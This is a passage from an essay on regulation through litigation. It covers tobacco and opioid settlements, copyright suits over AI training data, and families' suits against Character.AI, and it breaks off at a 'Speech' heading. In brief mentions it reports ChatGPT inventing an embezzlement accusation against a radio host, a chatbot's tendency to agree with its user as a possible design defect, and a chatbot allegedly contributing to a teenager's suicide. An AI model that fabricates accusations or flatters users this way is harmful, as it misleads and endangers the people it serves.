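# Regulation through litigation and the governance of AI

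## How lawsuits come to set policy: tobacco and opioids

Regulation through litigation means setting industry-wide rules or charges through lawsuits and settlements instead of statutes or agency rules. The phrase became common in the United States after state governments sued the cigarette companies in the 1990s. Critics of those suits use it as an accusation, while some legal scholars use it neutrally for something American courts do regularly. Usually a legislature passes a statute, an agency works out the detail, and a court decides whether somebody has broken the rule. In regulation through litigation, the lawsuit comes first, often because the legislature has declined to act, and the rule comes from the judgment or settlement.

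Most of these suits rest on tort law, which lets a person who has been wrongfully injured claim money from whoever caused the injury. The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A mass tort involves many people bringing injury claims against the same defendants over the same product or conduct. Governments often sue for public nuisance, claiming that a defendant unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public. Before trial, each side can force the other to hand over documents and testimony, a stage called discovery. Many cases end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays or promises something and the plaintiff drops the claim. If a judge enters the settlement as a court order, it becomes a consent judgment, or consent decree, and the court can punish a party that breaks it.

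### Four routes from a lawsuit to a rule

A suit can make policy through precedent. An appellate ruling binds the lower courts in later cases, so companies can learn what they will be liable for from a decision about a competitor. Precedent can also protect an industry. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a federal labelling statute blocked most claims that cigarette makers had failed to warn smokers, though it allowed claims of fraud. The Cipollone family never collected anything. Their lawyers gave up shortly before a retrial, having spent more than $500,000 of their own money over nearly a decade (Engstrom and Rabin 2021, *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*).

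Damages can work like a tax. A company that expects to pay for the harm its product does will raise the price to cover the cost, and some buyers will buy less. Economists call a cost that neither buyer nor seller bears an externality. Patrick Luff's *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation* (2015) treats damages as a way to shift that cost onto the product's makers and users.

Settlement terms can work like rules, and they can go further than a legislature could. Alabama's attorney general Bill Pryor argued that the advertising limits in the tobacco settlement would have violated the First Amendment if a legislature had imposed them, but that the constitutional objection became moot once the companies accepted the limits by contract. His remarks appear in the Manhattan Institute's *Regulation By Litigation* (1999), the transcript of a conference sponsored by opponents of such lawsuits.

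The last way lawsuits set policy is through discovery. Companies hold information about their products that no regulator has seen, and a plaintiff's lawyer has the legal power and a financial motive to get it. Once the documents are public, they can lead officials who had no part in the suit to act. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, it relied on three decades of internal company papers, many of which had come out in litigation.

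### The tobacco settlement of 1998

Smokers and their families filed hundreds of suits against the cigarette companies from 1954 on, but for forty years the companies lost nothing in court. In a memorandum, the industry told its defence lawyers to "refuse to settle any case for any amount". The lawyers questioned plaintiffs' neighbours, former spouses and childhood friends under oath, and one plaintiff dropped her suits after days of questions about her infertility and her adopted son's suicide. Juries tended to think smokers had chosen the risk.

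In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies on behalf of the state rather than individual smokers. He sought to recover what the state had spent on treating poor people with smoking-related illness. Because the state itself had not smoked, the companies could not argue that it had assumed the risk. Moore also hired experienced private lawyers on contingency, to be paid only out of what they won, which let the state match the companies' resources. Most other states had filed similar suits by the summer of 1997.

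The Mississippi case never established whether the legal theory was sound. The state's supreme court declined, by six votes to one, to rule before trial on whether Moore could bring the suit, and the companies settled less than a week before the trial was due to start. Michael Wallace, who had represented Philip Morris in the case, explained at the Manhattan Institute conference why a defendant might not wait for an appeal. Mississippi required a losing party to post a bond of 125 percent of the judgment. Under such rules, even a doubtful claim can produce a very large settlement. In an unrelated case, a funeral company facing a half-billion-dollar verdict could not raise the $625 million bond. It settled for a reported $130 million and later went bankrupt.

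The parties first tried to get Congress to enact their bargain. In 1997 the companies agreed to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, give up outdoor advertising and vending machines, and accept regulation by the FDA. In return they wanted immunity from class actions and punitive damages, and a yearly cap of $5 billion on what individual claimants could recover. Public health activists pressed for tougher terms. The bill grew to $516 billion and lost the immunity provision. The industry then withdrew its support, and the Senate debated the bill but did not pass it.

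The settlements that replaced it did not need a vote in Congress. The companies settled separately with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota for about $40 billion. In November 1998, the four largest manufacturers (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The states gave up their claims, including future claims for the cost of treating smokers, and tried to give up their cities' and counties' claims too. Individual smokers kept the right to sue.

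The commonly quoted total was about $206 billion over 25 years, but the payments have no end date. The agreement sets a base amount for each year, starting at $4.5 billion in April 2000 and rising to $8 billion in 2004 and $9 billion from 2018 on. It adjusts that amount for inflation and the number of cigarettes sold, then divides it among the original signatories by current market share. Each company's payment therefore depends on its current sales, as an excise tax would, and not on what it told smokers in the 1960s.

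This charge came to roughly 28 cents a pack in 2000. The base payments due that year were $6.97 billion, including an initial instalment of $2.47 billion in January. Engstrom and Rabin put American consumption at nearly 25 trillion cigarettes over half a century, which averages about 500 billion a year, or 25 billion packs of twenty. The true figure could differ by several cents, because this estimate uses the long-run average instead of actual sales in 2000, and the payments before adjustment.

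The marketing rules resemble an agency's regulations. The agreement bars the companies that signed it from targeting people under 18 or using cartoons, and it made them take down their billboards and transit advertisements within 150 days. They may not put brand names on clothing, pay for cigarettes to appear in films, or sponsor concerts and team sports under a cigarette brand. The industry also had to dissolve its lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA)* lists plenty of marketing that remained legal, including signs of up to fourteen square feet at shops (even shops near schools), advertisements in newspapers and magazines, and the Marlboro cowboy. Each state enforces the terms through a consent judgment in its own courts, where a company that defies an enforcement order risks fines and contempt.

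The settlement bound only the manufacturers that signed it, so others owed the states nothing and could sell more cheaply. The signatories protected themselves with a clause that ties their payments to their combined market share. If that share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, and a firm of economists finds that the settlement was a significant cause, the payments drop by three percent for each point lost beyond the first two. A fall of seven points therefore cuts the payments by 15 percent. Once the loss beyond the first two points exceeds 16⅔ points, the rate of reduction changes, and the payments would reach zero if the signatories lost the whole market.

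A state can avoid the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a statute that burdens manufacturers outside the settlement. The model statute requires these manufacturers either to join the settlement or to pay a set amount per cigarette into escrow as security for future claims. The reductions that a complying state avoids fall on states that have not complied, so every legislature had reason to act before its neighbours. In 1999 Heidi Heitkamp, then North Dakota's attorney general, told a state legislative committee that the state would always receive at least 35 percent of its money with the statute, but might receive nothing without it. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids interpreted the clause as an attempt to have states push outside manufacturers into accepting both the payments and the marketing limits. About 40 more companies have since joined, according to *Master Settlement Agreement*,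 a summary by the Truth Initiative, the anti-smoking foundation that the settlement created.

The clause also gave the companies a way to dispute what they owed. An arbitration panel did not decide until September 2013 which of the contested states had diligently enforced their statutes in 2003. The Tobacco Settlement Authority, a public body in Washington State, reported to its investors that the panel had found for nine of them.

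### Who should make such rules

*Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi, 2002), the best-known critique, came out four years after the settlement and collects case studies of tobacco, guns, lead paint, breast implants and health insurers. It argues that litigation puts financial pressure on companies to accept policies that the public had little part in shaping and for which nobody answers to voters. It also argues that the power to tax moves from the legislature to the litigants, and that no one in the negotiations represents citizens who are neither plaintiffs nor defendants. Smokers, who paid the 28 cents, are one example. Arbitrators had awarded Moore's lawyers alone $1.4 billion, and the volume calls for more public scrutiny of lawyers' fees and for competitive bidding whenever a government hires outside counsel to sue.

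New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, defended the suits at the Manhattan Institute conference, though he said he would never have signed such a fee contract. He said the suits applied settled law to companies that had lied, and that the companies negotiated because their lies were coming out. His claim about settled law is hard to believe, because even Engstrom and Rabin, who on the whole favour the litigation, call the legal theory behind the suits novel and wholly untested.

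Luff argues that critics should compare courts with the regulators that existed instead of an ideal one. Congress had repeatedly exempted tobacco from health statutes, and the industry's political influence kept it from passing comprehensive regulation. The FDA tried to regulate tobacco, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had no authority to do so. Courts could hear the states' claims without new powers from Congress. Litigation also produced information that the agencies had never obtained, because lawyers who stood to earn a share of the recovery pursued it harder than officials did.

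Luff's case is good on both counts, though he acknowledges that the most damaging early papers came from two whistleblowers, one of them a law-firm paralegal who had copied more than four thousand pages. But he deliberately sets aside whether courts are a legitimate place to make such policy, which is the centre of Viscusi's complaint. The states' lawyers and four companies were not necessarily entitled to act in a legislature's place just because it was blocked. The North Dakota hearing also bears on legitimacy, because elected legislators did vote on part of the scheme, but under the threat of losing money if they voted no.

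The two sides also count costs differently. Pryor cited Viscusi's conclusion that cigarette taxes already more than covered what governments spent on smokers' illnesses, which would leave the states with no loss to recover. Luff uses a federal estimate that smoking costs society $193 billion a year, half of it in lost productivity, and concludes that the litigation made the market pay only about one-twentieth of that. Both can be right, because the cost to society includes much more than government spending.

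### What happened after the settlement

The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 15.7 percent in 2013, according to federal survey figures that Luff reports. Among adults, it fell from about 42 percent in the early 1960s to 14 percent by the time Engstrom and Rabin wrote. A higher price should have discouraged some smokers, but these trends do not show how much of the decline was due to the settlement. The adult decline began decades earlier, 38 states raised cigarette taxes substantially between 1988 and 1998, and bans on smoking in public places were spreading in the same years. Engstrom and Rabin cite a 2002 study by Paul Chung and colleagues as evidence that manufacturers at times flouted the limits on advertising to young people.

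The states spent most of the money on things other than tobacco control. The agreement did not require them to spend it on tobacco control, although they were generally expected to when they signed. From 2000 to 2019 they put 2.6 percent of their revenue from the settlement and tobacco taxes into programmes to prevent smoking or help smokers quit. New York spent $700,000 on a sprinkler system for a public golf course, and North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers. The states had some justification, because they had paid smokers' medical bills with money that might otherwise have gone to parks and roads, and could claim to be repaying those budgets. Some states wanted cash at once. Washington sold 29.2 percent of its payments from July 2003 onward to the Tobacco Settlement Authority. Since the payments shrink when cigarette sales fall, a state that depends on them has a financial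 interest in people continuing to smoke.

The disclosure requirements worked better. The companies had to support lifting the court orders that kept their papers secret, and to post them online at their own expense. The collection now holds nearly 15 million documents. Engstrom and Rabin base much of their defence of public health litigation on such disclosures. Under their "catalyst theory", a lawsuit draws attention to a problem and uncovers hidden facts, public opinion shifts, and legislators find it safer to act. Philip Morris ranked as the second most admired company in America in a 1990 *Fortune* survey, but by 1999 it had the worst reputation in the country in another national survey. In 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA the authority that the Supreme Court had denied it.

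The order of events fits the theory, but Engstrom and Rabin call their causal claims tentative. The statute came eleven years after the settlement, and many other things may have contributed to it in that time. Still, the process ended in an ordinary law, which binds every manufacturer and which Congress can amend.

### Opioids: the same method under harder conditions

Litigation over prescription opioids began much as tobacco litigation had. Between 2001 and 2013, at least 5,000 people brought suits, mainly against Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. Apart from one sizeable settlement in 2007, they got very little. Purdue told its lawyers to spend whatever they needed, and it portrayed the plaintiffs as criminals and abusers. A second wave began in 2014 when Chicago sued, and more than 2,700 states, cities, counties, tribes and hospitals eventually brought suits. Several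 lawyers from the tobacco cases, including Moore, took leading roles.

Engstrom and Rabin show why the tobacco model fitted the opioid litigation badly. The cigarette companies could resolve most of their litigation with governments by settling with the states. The opioid plaintiffs were mostly local governments, and only about a tenth of those that could sue had done so. A company might settle with every government that had sued and face a new wave of suits the next day. Dan Polster, the federal judge who oversaw the consolidated cases, approved a new kind of class that let local governments negotiate as a group, but an appeals court struck it down in 2020. The defendants were also more varied, because manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies had each handled the same pills.

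A charge per pill would also not have the same effect as a charge per pack of cigarettes, because many patients need opioids, and people with an addiction can turn to heroin or illicit fentanyl when pills become expensive or scarce. The usual excuse for regulating by lawsuit was also weaker for opioids, because Congress had already given federal agencies ample power over these drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration had a database that traced every pill from maker to point of sale, but made little use of it. The data became public only through the lawsuits and a court challenge by news organisations.

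The largest opioid settlement took effect in 2022. Three distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion. The distributors also had to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their shipment records, so that a pharmacy can no longer hide the size of its orders by splitting them among suppliers. State and local governments must spend at least 85 percent of the money they receive on measures against the epidemic, a condition the tobacco agreement lacked. In *The Opioid Litigation Unicorn*, Terry (2019) had predicted that any settlement would do more for the plaintiffs' political standing and their lawyers' income than for public health. The spending rule partly addresses that concern, but not his broader point that even a well-made settlement cannot fix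 the poverty and poor health care underlying the epidemic.

Governments fared worse where courts ruled on the legal theory. On 9 November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court voted five to one to overturn a $465 million public nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law does not cover making and selling a lawful product. Malcolm (2021), in *Using Public Nuisance Law to “Solve” the Opioid Crisis*, welcomed the outcome and argued that the political branches should provide the remedy. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that a state statute bars public nuisance claims based on the sale of products, in a case where a trial judge had ordered three pharmacy chains to pay two counties about $650 million. Neither ruling undid the national settlement, which rests on the companies' consent. Its shipment rules therefore govern most of the American market for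 these drugs, although both courts rejected the main claim behind them.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The US Supreme Court rejected its first reorganisation plan in 2024 because the plan shielded the Sackler family, the company's owners, from suits by people who had not agreed to it. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a replacement worth about $7.4 billion.

The same four routes are open to people who sue AI developers, beginning with authors and publishers who object to their work being used as training data.

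## Copyright suits over AI training data

Copyright gives the owner of a book, article or song the exclusive right to copy it. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict text from billions of written works, which its developer has to copy. Developers have mostly copied these works without asking the copyright owners. Congress has not passed a statute on whether they may, so authors, newspapers and record companies have sued.

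### Fair use and statutory damages

The developers' main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges invented the doctrine, and in 1976 Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act as four factors for courts to weigh together:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask whether the copying is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
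2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel gets more protection than a factual report.
3. How much of the work the defendant copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

AI developers usually copy whole works, so they rely on the first factor and deny harm under the fourth. Congress deliberately left the test flexible. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) quotes a 1976 House report saying that courts must be free to adapt the doctrine case by case, especially while technology is changing quickly.

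Copyright owners also have an advantage over most people who say AI has harmed them. An owner who registered a work in time can seek statutory damages without proving any loss. The court awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Someone with a different complaint usually has to prove an injury and its cause. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. He lost in May 2025. Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026) note in *AI Litigation Roundup* that the person who received the false answer knew it was false and never repeated it.

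### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest payment so far came from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, even though it had won on the main question. Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic, which had bought and scanned printed books and had also downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in northern California, ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, calling it "transformative—spectacularly so". He treated downloading and keeping pirated copies as a separate act, which the later training did not excuse.

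That left the piracy claim for trial, on behalf of a class of copyright owners. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 works at about $3,000 each. The statutory range shows what Anthropic was avoiding:

| Amount per work | Total for 500,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $375 million |
| $3,000 (settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $15 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $75 billion |

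For each work, Anthropic paid four times the minimum statutory damages and one-fiftieth of the maximum for wilful infringement. The class did not have to show that any author had lost sales. As in Mississippi's tobacco case, the parties settled before any appeals court had ruled on the legal theory.

A federal judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, overruling every objection. About 350 authors had opted out, some of them to sue on their own. The judge set aside roughly $101.5 million for the class's lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. That is just under 7 percent of the fund. Authors and publishers with claims to the same book must agree on how to split its share. If they cannot, they have 60 days to submit documents, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

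### Market harm in Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case against Meta, which had trained its Llama models on pirated books. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey, had sued. Like Alsup, Chhabria called the training highly transformative and ruled for the developer on fair use, but his reasoning about the fourth factor was nearly the opposite of Alsup's.

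Both judges rejected one theory of harm as circular. Authors had argued that unlicensed training deprived them of the fees a developer would otherwise pay for a training licence, but the judges reasoned that an owner loses a licence fee only if the law entitles the owner to charge one.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce huge numbers of new ones, which may take sales from human authors even without copying their sentences. Alsup compared this to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create too many competing books, and said copyright law does not protect authors against that. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because one product can generate far more text than pupils could. He expected dilution to defeat fair use in many cases. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had barely argued it and had offered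 no useful evidence, so he ruled against them, while stressing that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful.

The disagreement is about whether copyright protects authors from competition in general or only from copies and close substitutes. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Sag (2026) takes the narrower view. He argues that dilution is a speculative harm to authors collectively, which a system of individual rights handles poorly. This objection is serious because no single author can show that a large number of machine-written novels came from copying that author's book. Chhabria's approach has the advantage of taking the statute's words at face value, since the fourth factor covers the effect on the work's market without requiring that the effect come from a copy. His approach also requires evidence about particular markets, which might differ between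 romance novels and news.

### The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, saying that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT and other products. In April 2025 the federal courts put about a dozen similar cases before one judge, Sidney Stein in Manhattan, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. One of these was a suit that the Authors Guild had brought three months before the Times sued.

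Stein has twice narrowed the Times's case but left its central claims in place. In April 2025 he refused to dismiss most of it. On 6 August 2026 he dismissed the claims for contributory infringement (helping others to infringe) and trademark dilution. The surviving claims are direct infringement, vicarious infringement (profiting from infringement that the defendant could have stopped) and the removal of copyright information such as notices and credits. The Times filed a revised complaint two weeks after that ruling.

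#### The fight over chat logs

Much of the dispute between those rulings concerned discovery. The publishers wanted users' conversations with ChatGPT to see how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the Times had first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million. OpenAI appealed to Stein, lost, and produced them with names and other identifying details removed.

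In March 2026 Wang went further and ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the Times and 16 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence. In October the court granted OpenAI's motion to strike a study that the plaintiffs had cited. OpenAI said the plaintiffs' lawyers had paid for the study without disclosing it.

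The millions of people who typed those conversations were not parties to the case. Viscusi's complaint about tobacco, that nobody represented the public, also applies to them, though OpenAI had a commercial reason to argue for their privacy.

#### The motions for summary judgment

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because no material fact is in dispute. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* contrasts the figures each side chose. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken.

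Both figures could be accurate because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure covers ChatGPT's output and supports its argument that nobody uses the chatbot as a substitute for a newspaper. It does not count summaries or close paraphrases, which might also draw readers away from a publisher. The publishers' figure covers articles in the training data, and it matters for damages because they want an award for each article. At the $750 minimum, 10.8 million awards would come to $8.1 billion. The total could be much smaller because the Copyright Act counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a court might treat a whole day's newspaper as a compilation.

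The US Department of Justice had backed OpenAI in a brief three days earlier. It argued that developers copy articles to build an interactive model, which is a different purpose from informing readers. It also warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees, that most of the money would go to established media companies, and that foreign competitors would gain. The worry about competition has some basis, since few start-ups could have paid what Anthropic paid. But the department took no position on whether a licensing system would be practical. Its brief covers only the copying done for training, so a judge who accepted all of it would still have to decide how pirated sources, or answers that repeat an article, affect the case.

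The publishers responded in late October by asking Stein not to find fair use, and said the technology companies envisage a world in which they can copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, proposed a distinction between training and retrieval that neither side had asked for. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the foundation considers the training of ChatGPT's models likely fair use. It takes the opposite view of retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches a web page to answer a question and reproduces material from it. Under this approach, a chatbot that fetched a page would have to obey the page's licence, which in Wikipedia's case requires credit.

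There is good precedent for judging training and retrieval separately. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers New York considered Google's scanning of library books and assessed the search function, the snippets shown to readers and the copies given back to libraries separately. It found all three fair. An AI answer based on a retrieved article has a weaker claim to fair use than training does, because it can give readers the article's content on the day of publication, when the publisher most needs them to visit its site.

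Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the News/Media Alliance, the main actors' union and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on the plaintiffs' side, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association on OpenAI's. Writers' groups split, with the Writers Guilds supporting the plaintiffs and the Authors Alliance supporting OpenAI. The briefs resemble the comments an agency collects before making a rule, except that a judge, unlike an agency, need not respond to the significant ones. In late November, OpenAI's chronology of the case still listed no ruling on fair use.

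### The first appellate ruling

An appeals court has now ruled in a smaller and older case. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, pairing questions with passages. The contractor's writers based many questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for the company's research service, Westlaw. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. The trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes matched the memos so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

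On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor for a very similar purpose. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court accepted that training an AI program was an intermediate step that arguably made the use slightly different, but called the use "minimally transformative at best".

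Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, sees it as a warning to companies like OpenAI. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Before the argument, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) had set out the main differences from generative AI cases: Ross's system generated no new text, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed directly.

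These differences do not all favour the larger developers. A chatbot that writes emails and translates documents differs more from a newspaper than Ross did from Westlaw, which helps OpenAI on the first factor. But under the second factor, copying dry legal summaries should be easier to excuse than copying novels, yet Ross still lost. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Judges in New York and California, where most of the large AI cases are pending, can disregard it.

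### Licences and changes in data sourcing

The suits have coincided with many licensing deals, but only some clearly resulted from them. The best evidence comes from music, where record companies sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from text prompts. Ryan and colleagues report settlements that came with licences. The causes of the news deals are harder to judge. OpenAI made agreements with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023, before the Times sued, and with News Corp, Condé Nast, The Atlantic and others afterwards. A publisher's threat to sue probably raised the price, but OpenAI also had reason to pay because a licence can supply paywalled archives and live news that it could not easily take from the open web.

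The deals may in turn affect the law. If many developers pay for training data, publishers can cite those payments as evidence of a working market that unlicensed copying damages. Sag objects that a licence signed to gain access or avoid litigation does not prove that a broader market exists. His objection has force because plaintiffs could otherwise create evidence of harm by suing developers until one paid for a licence.

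The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2026, also asks Congress to consider letting rights holders negotiate licences collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. It says that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright, and suggests that legislation on collective bargaining should not address when a licence is required. If training is fair use, a developer needs to pay only for content it cannot otherwise obtain lawfully, so rights holders would have less to sell even if they could bargain together.

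Ryan and colleagues see courts converging on a rough rule that lawfully sourced data supports a fair use defence and pirated data exposes a developer to damages. They advise companies that buy AI tools to find out what data their vendors used. The *Bartz* suit cannot explain Anthropic's own change in sourcing, which began about six months earlier. According to Alsup's opinion, the company hired a former Google book-scanning executive in February 2024 to obtain books by other means. Worry about the law may still have been a reason, because authors were already suing OpenAI and Meta.

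### Whether this is regulation

The *Bartz* settlement binds Anthropic and the class members who did not opt out. It sets no precedent, and a competitor that downloaded the same pirate library owes nothing under it. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement sets no standard for how it must train later models. The release covers only past conduct and excludes claims about Claude's output. Unlike the tobacco companies' yearly payments, Anthropic's $3,000 per work is a single payment for past copying, so it does not make each further use of Claude more expensive.

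The settlement also influences developers it does not bind, because a company that holds a pirated library can now reasonably estimate what it might have to pay. This is a rule of sorts, but a narrow one, and piracy was already illegal before anyone sued. Whether developers must pay to train on works they acquired lawfully remains open, and the answer would shape the whole industry. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), a victory for the Times could wreak havoc on AI companies' business models, while a loss could weaken publishers' control over their work. A decision with those effects would count as regulation, at least once an appeals court had upheld it.

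The law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman argues in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024) that courts are already regulating AI, and that people overlook this because private parties drive the process. In her view, the suits are settling who can seek redress for injuries from AI, when and where courts will hear their claims, and which harms the law will recognise. Her title adapts Frederick Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), which warned that a judge who makes a general rule while deciding one dispute may wrongly assume that the dispute is typical.

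The copyright cases support her argument about who gets heard. Ryan and colleagues rank copyright as the largest category of AI litigation, both by number of cases and by money at stake. Statutory damages help explain this, because they make it worthwhile for lawyers to sue a technology company without proof of lost sales. Congress set those amounts long before language models existed, so they don't reflect a judgment about which harms from AI deserve attention first.

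The opposing argument is for common-law rules, which judges develop case by case, using evidence about actual products. Alsup could separate training from keeping a pirated library because the record showed that Anthropic had done both. A legislature drafting a general rule in 2023 might have missed the distinction. Judicial mistakes also do limited damage at first. Chhabria was free to reject Alsup's reasoning within two days, and an appeals court can compare their arguments before setting a binding precedent. Congress asked judges to develop fair use this way, so the complaint about legitimacy is weaker here than it was for tobacco.

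But gradual rule-making depends on appeals, and large claims for damages encourage settlement before an appeal, as happened in *Bartz*. Gradual rule-making is also slow and expensive. Ross Intelligence closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, more than five years before the Third Circuit decided whether it had done anything wrong. The argument for common-law rule-making also does not address Solow-Niederman's point about which disputes reach a judge. Authors and publishers had registered works and could seek statutory minimum damages for each one, while people who say that a chatbot injured them or a relative have to build their claims from general tort law.

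## Families' suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Families who blame a chatbot for a death mostly rely on three claims. To prove negligence, they must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the death. To prove a design defect, they must show that the design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless, which is why lawyers call this strict liability. In California, where most of the suits are pending, a family that shows the design caused the injury can require the company to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. To prove failure to warn, families must show that the company knew or should have known about a danger, that its warning was inadequate, and that a better one would have made a difference.

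The companies answer that a chatbot is a service, not a product, which would rule out strict liability. They also say that the First Amendment protects its output as speech, or that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for it. They deny that the chatbot caused the death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service and predicts that causation will decide the negligence claims.

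Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, mainly to protect websites from liability for what their users post. It covers information that someone else supplied. A chatbot composes its own replies, so a company that invokes Section 230 has to argue that the words came from another source, such as the user's prompt or the training data. That argument looks hard to win, but courts have not settled the question.

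### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which a language model plays fictional characters, celebrities and other personas. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sometimes sexual. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

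His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google in October 2024. The claims brought by her lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (2024), included strict product liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss (*Order*, 2025). A judge at this stage must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway was deciding which claims could proceed, not whether Garcia was right. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

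#### Product and duty

Conway allowed the product claims only where they arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to filter out indecent content. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product because the plaintiff said the app itself had distracted a driver.

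This distinction works well for a missing age check but is much harder to apply to a language model's tendency to agree with its user. Training produces that tendency, so it is arguably a design choice, but a user encounters it only in the words the model produces.

On negligence, Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of her son, which is the usual basis for a duty to prevent a suicide. Conway found a duty anyway, because Florida law imposes one on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers.

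#### Speech

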